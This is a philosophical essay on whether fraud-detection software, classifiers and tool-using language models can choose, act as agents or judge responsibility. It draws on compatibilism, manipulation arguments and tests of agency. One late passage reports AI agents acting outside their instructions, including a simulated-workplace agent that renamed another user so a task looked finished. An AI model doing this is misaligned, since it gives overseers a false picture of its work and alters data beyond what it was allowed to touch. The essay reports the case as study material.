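Suppose a magistrate convicts a man for driving at 63 but would have acquitted him if an armed man had been chasing him. We can vary the case to test whether she is receptive to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. If she would accept one armed pursuer as an excuse but not three, she is not receptive, because her verdicts change with the facts but follow no intelligible pattern. If she would accept either one pursuer or three, and also a threat to the driver's child, she probably is.

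According to Fischer and Ravizza, the magistrate has guidance control over her verdict if the same mechanism that produced it would respond to different reasons, if there were any. This doesn't require that she could have reached another verdict in exactly the same circumstances, so a person can have guidance control even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything she does.

The logic tree in MiDAS fails this test. It had no condition for most of the facts that could have cleared somebody. If Dana's former employer had called the agency to say that her earnings stopped after six weeks, the tree could not have used that information. It also had no way to check whether silence was evidence of intent.

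A learned classifier does no better once training is over, because its features limit what it can take into account. The developers can refit it on new labels, which will change its weights. But a file marked "fraud" changes the weights in the same way whether the investigator was right or wrong, so the fitting procedure responds to the label and not to the reasons for it.

Choice is harder to rule out in language models, because nobody has to foresee which facts will be relevant. A user can add to the description of a speeding case that armed men were chasing the driver, and the finding may change. The model may also reply that the rule fits the case badly, or decline to apply it. This behavior looks like receptivity to reasons, but it could be sensitivity to wording, and List acknowledges that models may answer inconsistently when people phrase a request differently. A model that responds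 to reasons should acquit when the pursuers are "armed men" or "men with guns", and convict when they are "men with leaflets". Experiments would also be needed to establish whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its finding.

The ability to reinterpret or refuse a criterion therefore distinguishes a judge from a logic tree or an ordinary classifier, but not clearly from a language model. This ability has little to do with where the criteria came from. A logic tree written by another machine, or even by itself, would be just as unable to take account of the employer's telephone call.

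### Endorsing a criterion

A judge who thinks a speed limit of 50 is absurdly low can still convict a man who drove at 63. She decides the case, as does a judge who agrees with the limit and treats it as her own standard. Deciding guilt therefore cannot require endorsing the particular criterion. At most it requires endorsing something more general, such as the practice of applying the law as the legislature made it.

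Fischer and Ravizza's account of what makes a mechanism someone's own is closer to this general kind of endorsement. On their view, people come to own the processes that lead to their actions by taking responsibility for them. A person must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and she must accept that others can fairly praise or blame her for what she does through these processes. This view of herself must also be appropriately based on her evidence. Even ownership begins with other people, because children usually come to see themselves this way as a result of their parents' praise and blame.

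The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* contrasts two families of theories of free and responsible action. In internalist theories, whether a person acts freely and responsibly depends only on her psychological make-up when she acts, not on how she acquired it. In externalist theories, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, it also depends on her history. Internalism is incompatible with premise 3 because it makes the origin of a person's standards irrelevant. Fischer and Ravizza's theory doesn't support the premise either, because it requires the right sort of history, and a history in which other people supplied her standards can qualify.

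A logic tree and an ordinary learned classifier own nothing in this sense, because they have no view of themselves. A language model can write that it made a mistake and accepts the blame. Its developers may have trained it to write this, but that alone is no objection, because parents also train children to say sorry before they mean it. A more serious doubt is whether the words reflect any real acceptance of blame. A child who accepts blame remembers it and has to live with people who trust her less, whereas a model may carry nothing from one conversation to the next unless somebody gives it a memory. People also disagree about whether a model is a fair target of blame, so it is unclear what evidence could justify a model in regarding itself as one.

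Ownership of a mechanism is a condition for responsibility. A toddler who takes a biscuit instead of an apple has made a choice, even though she has not yet learned to accept blame for anything. A machine might likewise choose without owning its mechanism.

### Being designed to produce a result

Philosophers have discussed at length whether it matters that somebody designed an agent to act in a certain way, although they were arguing about people and determinism. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true, and List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Manipulation arguments are meant to refute compatibilism.

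The philosopher Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, in each of which a Professor Plum kills a person called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states whenever they like. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and this ensures that he decides to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
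2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, and this ensures the same decision.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature ensure the same reasoning and the same decision.

According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the mechanism behind Plum's decision meets the main compatibilist conditions in every case. For example, he would have spared White if he had seen a strong enough reason to. Pereboom claims that Plum is still not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, where he is in the same position as everybody else in a deterministic world.

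Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses a single story, in which a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, and she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, that will grow into a man who brings the event about. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, quotes Mele's description of this man, Ernie, as mentally healthy, self-controlled, reliable in his deliberation and free of compelled attitudes. According to the argument, Ernie still lacks freedom and responsibility because of the way Diana made his zygote, and his origin does not differ significantly from that of any other person in a deterministic universe. Determinism would therefore rule out freedom and responsibility for everyone.

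Compatibilists have two main replies. Hard-line compatibilists accept that the manipulated person is like everyone else and conclude that he is responsible after all. Fischer defends this view by telling Mele's story in the opposite order. He begins with a couple who conceive Ernie in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. Thirty years later, Ernie performs the same act after deliberating just as well. If we think this Ernie can be responsible, Fischer sees no reason for us to change our minds when we add a designer to the beginning of the story. Soft-line compatibilists say that control by another agent differs from ordinary causes, so Plum can lack responsibility in Case 1 and have it in Case 4.

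The philosopher Kristin Mickelson argues that Mele's original argument is invalid. Even if Ernie and everyone else in a deterministic universe lack free will, determinism may not be the reason. In her view, Ernie lacks it because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires. If she is right, the story implies that free will is impossible in any universe. Anyone who defends premise 3 by requiring machines to have created themselves in this way must also deny that judges have free will.

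Manipulation arguments therefore do not easily support premise 3. Both Pereboom and Mele need the claim that having a designer makes no significant difference. If defenders of the premise accept that claim, they must draw the same conclusion about machines and people. If they take the soft line, that designers do matter, they still have to show that machines resemble Plum or Ernie in the relevant way.

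Most of these systems don't closely resemble Ernie. Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do and made him so that he would do it. The designers of MiDAS never foresaw Dana's finding, and Amsterdam's developers didn't get the results they wanted. The developers of a language model know even less about any particular finding it will make. They train general tendencies into it, which is closer to Case 2 or Case 3. A benefits agency that told the model to assume every claimant was lying would be closer to the button in Case 1. The speed camera fits the defender's account best, since its designers wanted exactly the labels it gives.

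Being responsible for a choice is also different from making one. In all four cases Plum decides to kill White. Pereboom even designed Case 1 to leave Plum's agency intact, and compared the button's effect to that of smelling something disgusting. If his argument succeeds, it shows only that Plum is not responsible for his choice. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title, which is much closer to what premise 3 requires. But it covers only direct manipulation, as in Case 1, and programmers do not usually intervene before each finding.

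### Free will in a functional sense

Some philosophers now argue that AI systems could have free will. List defines free will by three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action. And its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He tests for these conditions by asking whether our best explanation of the system's behaviour has to treat it as an agent that makes choices. Neither the conditions nor the test depends on who supplied the system's goals.

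Rehak objects that AI systems are deterministic, and List answers by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a language model reads a case file and returns "guilty" if its random seed is 1 and "not guilty" if the seed is 2. A complete description of the computation includes the seed, so it allows only one result. Both results are possible under a higher-level description that covers only the file, the instructions and what the model represents about them. List argues that the alternatives that matter are the ones at this higher level, because we also describe human choices at that level, without mentioning neurons.

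Open alternatives are not enough, because a coin toss has them too. List's condition about making a difference addresses this. If a guilty finding rests on the model representing the defendant as having been at the scene, the condition requires that the model would not have returned "guilty" without that representation, and that with it, the model would also have returned "guilty" in other similar circumstances. The second requirement fails if changing the random seed changes the finding, so a model can meet the condition in clear cases and fail it in close ones.

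List does not think that every device has free will. Describing a thermostat as wanting a room to be warm, or a simple chess program as wanting to win, explains its behavior no better than a simpler description without beliefs or choices. By the same reasoning, the speed camera, the MiDAS logic tree and a classifier with two weights have no free will. A language model is a candidate only if it is impractical to explain its behavior without goals and beliefs.

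This seems to make free will depend on how much we understand. If engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of a language model, the model would seem to lose its free will even though nothing in it had changed. List answers that we can treat an explanation's success as evidence of a real capacity, not as the capacity itself. We would then say that we had been wrong to think the model had free will.

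It is also unclear whether the models have beliefs. Rehak denies that AI systems have internal representations, whereas List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times. This finding counts against a blanket denial, but a model could have an accurate map of New York and still have no stable belief about whether a defendant was there.

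List also discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's objection that such systems act only when people prompt them, so we should speak of collaboration between humans and machines. List replies that an agent can be dormant part of the time, like a hibernating animal, and that a drone ordered to watch a coastline for months could respond flexibly to threats nobody had defined beforehand. A juror, too, gives a verdict only when a court asks her for one.

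In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) goes further than List and claims that some agents built from language models already have functional free will. These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent in the game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. He argues that we have to assume they have free will to understand and predict what they do. The drone is weak evidence, since its inventor can give it whatever capacities the argument requires. Voyager is a real system, but choosing what to do next in a game is very different from weighing testimony. Neither Martela nor List thinks free will in this sense is enough for moral responsibility.

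*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that his conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. Following the philosopher Robert Kane, it holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and that a goal written by a developer is never the system's own. This repeats premise 3, and the parity reply applies to it, because no judge is the ultimate source of her ends. The critique also accuses List of treating goals and beliefs as convenient summaries that cause nothing. This is unfair, because one of his three conditions is that they cause the action.

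A more practical objection in the critique is that developers could use List's view to escape blame by saying that the system decided and they did not. Developers might well try this, but that wouldn't make the view false. An employer can be liable for what an employee freely chooses to do at work, so a choice by the system need not excuse the company behind it.

The critique proposes that free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. The ability to revise goals is a better candidate than their origin for what separates people from current machines, because a person can revise a goal she got from her parents. But reaching a verdict doesn't require revising ultimate goals. A juror who applies the judge's definition of theft, weighs conflicting testimony from two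 witnesses and votes to convict has made a choice without doing so.

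## Whether a classifier meets any test of agency

The argument from programming also concludes that a machine has no agency of its own. For that it needs premise 5, that agency requires choosing one's own criteria. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed several tests of agency, and few of them depend on who chose a system's criteria. The tests disagree about which machines are agents, so it is easiest to compare them on the same five systems:

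- a speed camera with a limit of 50 km/h;
- a rule tree for benefit fraud, with fixed conditions like those in MiDAS;
- a frozen classifier, meaning a learned fraud classifier whose weights nobody changes after training;
- a continual learner, which picks claims to investigate and keeps adjusting its weights to what the investigations bring in;
- a language model with tools, which can search records, write to claimants and stop payments.

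### Beliefs and desires

The standard philosophical account of action goes back to G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson. As *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* summarises it, someone who acts wants a result, believes that an action is a means to it, and therefore performs the action. Davidson argued in 1963 that the desire and the belief must also cause the action. Suppose a caseworker wants to stop fraud and believes that referring a certain claim to investigators would help. If she then refers it by clicking the wrong button, her desire and belief did not cause the click, so she did not refer the claim intentionally.

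Davidson later pointed out that causation alone is not enough. A climber holding another man on a rope may want to be rid of the weight and believe that loosening his grip would do that. If the thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip, his desire and belief have caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way was.

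Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, mention two other views of agency. On the non-intentional view, a person can exercise agency without any prior intention, as when she hears music and jumps up to dance. The hierarchical view distinguishes kinds of agency by whether an agent can reflect on its own desires. A dog eats when it is hungry, while a person can notice that she eats under stress and decide to stop. Premise 5 requires something like this reflective agency, but the dog still has a simpler kind.

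Christian List and Philip Pettit define beliefs and desires by their function in *Group Agency* (2011), which Dai quotes in *Beyond Personhood* (2024). On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how it requires things to be, and it can process both so that it intervenes when the two do not match. They count a simple robot as an agent. A speed camera stores both a speed and a limit, but it fails their test because it does nothing to bring the speed down to the limit. Dai thinks a language model arguably passes, because its weights and internal activity represent the world, the user's prompt and its fine-tuning supply the motivation, and it intervenes by generating text.

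### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several strategies for predicting behaviour. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from physics, and taking the design stance means predicting it from how the thing is meant to work. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it, so Dennett did not look for beliefs and desires inside the system.

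*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. Dennett thought a thermostat was the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance could apply. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by a rule ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("it wants the room to be close to the setting"), so neither description has a clear advantage. A camera is a worse candidate than a thermostat because it does not steer anything towards a target.

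The intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts to its inputs. The Go program AlphaGo includes a neural network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves fairly well.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A device description gives the output for each input. An agent description gives a goal, and the predicted outputs are whatever would serve that goal, with an allowance for mistakes. Let *D* be the probability that a weighted mixture of device descriptions gives to the observed behaviour, and let *A* be the same for agent descriptions. If an observer starts out thinking that both kinds are equally likely, then

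P(agent | behaviour) = *A*/(*A* + *D*).

In the most general version, a device description that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A description ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight.

They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. One that turned at every wall did not. The rule "turn right at a wall" describes its path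 more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

By this method, the speed camera is a device, because "compare the speed with 50" fully describes what it does. The rule tree is also a device, even though its conditions may fill several pages. If it treats silence as fraud, assuming that its goal is to catch fraudsters would lead to poor predictions of its outputs.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. If the four balloons are the only goals allowed, a triangle whose actual goal was to explore the whole grid might look like a device. In the most general version, a device description can also contain a complete program for pursuing goals. Including that program makes the description longer by a fixed number of bits, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description.

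### Norms of one's own

A stricter account comes from biology and the study of embodied minds. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) restates three conditions for agency that Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009.

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and is not merely pushed around by them.
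- Normativity: the system regulates those dealings by norms that arise from what it needs to keep existing.

A standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane and the chemical network that make it a separate thing, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. It also moves itself towards the sugar. By contrast, when a nurse meets a patient's needs, the patient is not the one acting.

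An agent's norms can also come from its mental life. A person's habits sustain one another and form an identity, and someone who identifies as a philosopher will work hard to write her sentences correctly because of that identity.

Even this account does not support premise 5 as it stands. The bacterium did not choose for sugar to be good for it, and could not have chosen otherwise. The normativity condition requires that something be at stake for the system itself. A juror can satisfy it while applying a definition of theft she did not help write.

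### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test that counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe fails, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

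Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

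If it heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should head right. If the experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left (*q* = 0.1), the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It should also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right. If its choice changes in both cases, the mouse is choosing its direction to get the cheese.

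The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for example over many trials. If the experimenters move the cheese once without warning and the mouse goes the wrong way, this does not count against its agency.

Kenton and colleagues also criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues for using only what a system actually does, which may lead to classifying something that is optimal by accident as an agent. They add that the method works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because even an arbitrary choice between two options has a very short description.

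### If a "fraud" label freed people

Suppose a benefits agency reverses its procedure, so that a "fraud" label closes the case in the claimant's favour, and a "no fraud" label leads to an investigation and, if she has cheated, a penalty. Suppose also that an "over the limit" result in a roadside test cancels a fine.

None of the three systems is an agent by this test. The camera would still label a car at 63 "over the limit", because it has no input about what happens to drivers. The rule tree would still return "fraud" for the same claims, and the frozen classifier would give each claimant the same score as before.

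Whether a classifier counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. In the same way, designers who knew that a "fraud" label would free people would have swapped the labels on the classifier's rule tree.

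The training that produced the frozen classifier is harder to judge. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for what its actions bring about. Kenton and colleagues count that training process as an agent, but not, in general, the fixed policy it produces. An ordinary fraud classifier learns from labelled files instead, and its error measure doesn't include what later happens to the claimant. If the agency reversed its procedure for handling claimants and refitted the model on the same files, it would get the same weights. The fitting procedure would respond to swapped labels in the files, because they would change its error. The system responds to what happens to claimants only if we include the developers and officials who decide what to do with the labels.

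The continual learner keeps training while it is in use. Suppose that an investigation costs $200 and recovers $1,000 from a claimant who has cheated, and that the system learns from the money each choice brings in. Investigating a claimant who has a probability *p* of having cheated brings in 1,000*p* − 200 dollars on average, and leaving her alone brings in nothing. Under the old procedure, the system therefore learns to return "fraud" when *p* is above 0.2. Under the new one, only a "no fraud" label leads to an investigation. The system will at first keep returning the old labels and lose the money it used to recover. If it sometimes tries both labels on similar claims, it will eventually learn to return "no fraud" when *p* is above 0.2 and "fraud" otherwise, and so pass the test.

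The system passes only because its feedback reflects the change. Suppose instead that the agency still investigates everyone labelled "fraud" but lets the cheats go, and that the system learns from a box the investigator ticks when someone has cheated. The investigator ticks the same boxes as before, so the system's choices will not change, which shows that it is pursuing ticks rather than penalties.

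The language model may change its outputs without retraining if it learns about the new procedure from a user or while searching the agency's records. If its instructions are to make sure that only people who cheated pay a penalty, it should start returning "no fraud" for those people. How reliably a particular model would do this needs to be tested.

A system instructed to report accurately who cheated should not change its outputs when it learns that they will have a different effect. An honest witness would not change her evidence if she learned that it would free the defendant instead of convicting him, but she would change her words if she learned that the court had misunderstood one of them. So a system whose outputs stay the same in a single test may still be an agent. The experimenter has to change an effect that matters to a goal the system might have. There is no such effect for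 the camera, because it cannot receive information about what its labels do.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition of agency that ignores how a system was created. The method looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and its behaviour as a solution to a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot directly see the full state of the world. Even a machine with no outputs, which cannot affect anything real, can have an interpretation in which it influences its surroundings, so a consistent interpretation alone is rather weak evidence of agency.

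### The five systems compared

The table extends each test to the five systems from the examples its proponents discuss.

| Test | Speed camera | Rule tree | Frozen classifier | Continual learner | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause its actions | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Treating it as rational is a useful way to predict it | No | No | Depends on its size | Yes | Yes |
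| A goal describes its behaviour better than a rule | No | No | Depends on its size | Probably | Probably |
| It sustains itself and has norms of its own | No | No | No | No | No |
| It would adapt if its outputs had other effects | No | No | No | Yes, if its feedback shows the change | Yes, if it learns of the change and its goal is affected |
| It would adapt, counting the process that made it | Yes | Yes | Only if that includes the people who use its labels | Yes | Yes |

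The cells about beliefs and desires depend on whether functional states count as beliefs and desires. The continual learner has an estimate of how likely each claimant is to have cheated, and its choices tend to increase the money recovered, so it plausibly meets List and Pettit's conditions. Davidson himself thought that only a creature that can interpret speech has beliefs. His view rules out the continual learner, but whether it rules out the language model is disputed.

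A frozen classifier with two weights is easy to describe as a formula. One with millions of weights resembles AlphaGo's network, and "it tries to give the label an investigator would give" may be a much shorter description than the formula and still predict most of its outputs. The larger classifier still fails the causal test, because it would not adapt if its labels had different effects. Someone who finds it odd to call a frozen list of numbers an agent has a reason to prefer the causal test.

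The continual learner is only a probable agent by the method of Orseau and colleagues, because its goal may not be the only short explanation of how it learns. "It tries to recover as much money as possible" accounts for every change in its weights, but a learning rule of a few lines of code may also account for them.

### Whether the answer depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which consists of four choices that the system itself does not determine.

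An observer first has to decide what counts as part of the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, where the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A fraud-detection system may likewise include only the weights, the weights and the program that adjusts them, or the weights, the program and the staff.

The observer also has to choose which variables to include before asking whether the system is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own test depends on this choice. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, their procedure will label those effects as decisions. Leaving out the official who chose a fraud threshold may therefore make the threshold look like the software's decision.

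Whether a system has a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° wants 20°, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone cannot rule out such goals, and any behaviour is consistent with a system that values every outcome equally.

Finally, the observer has to choose which changes count as adapting. If a language model is given a description of the new procedure and swaps its labels, one observer may say that it has adapted, while another may say that its weights define a fixed function that received a different input. The second description would be equally true of a rule tree with a switch marked "labels reversed", which would adapt only to that one change.

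Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They show that people need to say what they are including before they argue about agency. But they also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow from there being a choice. A car travelling at 63 km/h relative to the road has a speed of zero relative to the driver's seat, but speed limits use the road as the frame because they exist to protect people on and near it. The purpose of a question about agency can often settle the frame too. A public body that wants to know whether its software will react to a new penalty should draw the boundary around the software as deployed. If it wants to know why the software penalises the wrong people, it should include whoever trained the software.

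### Degrees of agency

Some researchers treat agency as a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal test and define "functional agency" by three abilities, each a matter of degree: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes.

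| System | Generating actions | Representing outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None | None |
| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimate of where the object is | Models how its grip moves things | Changes its own parameters |
| Language model | Uses the context of the session | Correlations between prompts and responses | Uses new context, with fixed parameters |
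| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Can imagine what would have happened otherwise | Can rethink how to learn |

By these standards, the continual learner adapts more deeply than the language model because it changes its own weights, but the language model can use far more kinds of information, so there is no single order from least to most agentic. The language model's grade for how it represents outcomes is also open to doubt once it has tools, because it can then act and observe the result. Miehling and colleagues themselves argue that interacting with the environment can give a whole system better causal reasoning than its parts have.

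Functional agency is autonomy in choosing how to pursue a goal. A system can have a great deal of it even when someone else supplied the goal, so functional agency does not require the autonomy over goals that premise 5 requires.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is how far a system can act without external direction, and efficacy is how much it can change its environment. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, in which case the system is not an agent, to generating goals without limit. They point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile with different tools. A language model that only advises a caseworker can affect a claimant only through the caseworker, but one that can stop payments can affect the claimant directly.

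Separate scales are useful because a system can do great harm with very little agency. A rule tree that issues penalties automatically may ruin a claimant without having any goal. (It is also hard to place on their scale of efficacy. They distinguish simulated environments, environments that a system affects through human intermediaries, and physical ones, and a program that takes money directly from somebody's tax refund does not fit neatly into any of these.)

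### The case against calling any of them an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions from 2009 to ChatGPT and conclude that it is not an autonomous agent. It fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running. It also isn't clear which part would be the agent, since the weights transform any text they are given and the hardware runs the same way whatever the text is about. It fails the normativity condition because its goals come from an error measure that people chose, and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk. They add that a model can often find its own mistakes when asked to, but does not notice them unprompted. This is less true of newer models, which often check their work as they go.

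They think that ChatGPT partly meets the condition of being the source of its actions. It responds to a prompt, but it also reads its own output as it writes, so it can change the situation it is responding to. Memory, planning and tools strengthen this ability. But they still do not consider ChatGPT an agent, because it lacks individuality and norms of its own.

They propose a different vocabulary, which separates actions from operations. An agent defines an action from within by its own purposes, while a mechanism carries out an operation that outsiders interpret as serving an end. The same task can be either, so sorting benefit claims is an action when a caseworker does it and an operation when software does it. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a sort of library that can talk.

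*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects to traditional accounts that take human agency as the standard, because they exclude most animals as well as machines. This is a fair objection to theories that require human-like deliberation, but it does not apply to the biological account, which counts bacteria as agents. The biological account's link to guilt is unclear, because it is hard to see why being able to die should help anyone weigh two conflicting statements. Its defenders could answer that a system with nothing at stake cannot care whether it gets the answer right. That is a serious point about judgement, but a system without such care could still adapt its actions to a goal.

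The word "agent" therefore has at least two meanings. In the biological account, an agent is a being with interests of its own, and none of the five systems qualifies. A system passes the causal test if it directs its behaviour towards a result, which the continual learner and the language model can do. People who say that software has no agency "of its own" usually mean the biological sense. They may well be right, but it does not follow that the software's behaviour is not goal-directed.

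In 2026 several developers reported that their AI agents had acted outside their instructions. The instructions therefore did not fully determine what the systems did, but the same is true of a broken thermostat. It would be better evidence of goal-directed behaviour if a system changed its approach when the first one failed. Miehling and colleagues describe an AI agent in a simulated workplace that could not find the user it was looking for, so it renamed another user to match. Researchers could apply the causal test by changing the task so that renaming a user no longer made it look finished, then checking whether the agent stopped doing it. If it did, the renaming served a goal, but that goal could still have come entirely from the assignment and the agent's training.

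### Moral agency and consciousness

An agent need not be a moral agent. The bacterium meets the 2009 conditions for agency, but nobody blames it for an infection. List and Pettit, again as Dai quotes them, give three conditions for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must face a choice between morally better and worse options, be able to understand and judge those options, and have the control needed to choose between them.

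The continual learner's choices matter morally to the people it investigates, but it cannot judge those choices morally because it represents only features and money. Dai allows that a language model might be able to make moral judgements but doubts that it has the necessary control. A model that only drafts recommendations can judge that a claimant deserves leniency but has no power to grant it. This argument is weaker for models with tools, because a model that can stop or continue a payment controls that outcome. The harder question is then whether the model understands what it is judging.

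Dai also rejects comparing AI systems to people at all. On the view Dai calls volitional, which draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. AI systems do not qualify as agents on this view. Dai would treat an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims settled what it should do.

None of the tests in the first table requires a system to be conscious, except perhaps the one about beliefs and desires, if a belief has to be conscious. Miehling and colleagues explicitly define agency by function, not experience. A bacterium can pass the biological test whether or not it has experiences, while a patient who wakes during surgery under a paralysing drug is conscious but unable to act. Passing the causal test is therefore no evidence that a machine suffers or cares. Doubting that a machine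 is conscious is also no reason to expect it to give up when something blocks its way.

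## What judging a person responsible involves

A machine that passed a test of agency might still be unable to judge whether somebody else is responsible for what she did. Many people think machines lack the kind of judgement this takes. To assess that claim, we need to know what a human fact-finder, such as a juror or a benefits officer, has to work out.

### Act, state of mind, capacity and excuse

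A fact-finder has to answer up to four questions. Did the person do the act? What did she intend, know or believe when she did it? Did she have the capacity to be responsible for anything at the time? And did she have an excuse, such as having been threatened, as Linda Hudson and Elaine Taylor were?

A speed camera records only the act, which is often enough for a fine because speeding usually requires no particular state of mind. Theft and fraud do require one, and nobody can observe it directly. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, gives the example of a man who admits to a fatal beating but says he never meant to kill. Jurors judging his intent can consider whether he struck a vital part of the body.

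Capacity depends more on the person than on the particular act. In England a child under ten cannot be guilty of any crime, and a defendant is not guilty if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. An excuse usually depends on the circumstances, as it did for Hudson and Taylor.

### One wrong number on a benefits form

A person's state of mind can separate fraud from an innocent error even when the form looks the same. Suppose Nora, who receives unemployment benefits, earns $400 in one week by painting a flat and spends $360 on paint and van hire. Her benefits form has a box for that week's earnings. The agency means earnings before expenses, so the correct entry is 400, but Nora enters 40.

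If she knew what the agency meant and typed 40 to keep her benefits, she lied. If she meant to type 400 and missed a zero, she made a mistake. If she thought "earnings" meant what she had left after expenses, she misunderstood the question, and 40 was a truthful answer to it as she understood it.

| | Lie | Mistake | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number she meant to type | 40 | 400 | 40 |
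| What she thought "earnings" meant | Before expenses | Before expenses | After expenses |
| Did she mean to give a true answer? | No | Yes | Yes |

Knowing which number she meant to type and what she thought the word meant is enough to tell the three cases apart. A program that compares the form with her customer's records has neither fact, and it will find the same $360 difference in all three cases.

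An investigator can look for evidence of both facts. A message in which Nora asked a friend how much she could safely declare would suggest a lie. If she had written 400 elsewhere on the same form, a mistake would be more likely. Receipts for $360 fit a misunderstanding, but they also fit a lie, because she would have bought paint either way. Her earlier forms could be better evidence. Suppose one week she returned some unused paint and added the refund to her earnings, which reduced her benefits. Someone trying to declare less would hardly have done that, so she probably believed the box was for what she had left.

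Some cases fall between a lie and a misunderstanding. Nora may have suspected that the agency wanted the full amount and avoided reading the instructions because they might confirm it. Depending on the law, that may be enough for fraud. And if she did lie, the fact-finder would still have to ask whether someone had forced her to, such as a violent partner.

Judging Nora takes evidence that a comparison of records leaves out and a good idea of how people fill in forms. It doesn't obviously require a special faculty. A language model with access to the messages, receipts and earlier forms could at least attempt it. Someone who thinks the model still could not judge her has to name something else it lacks.

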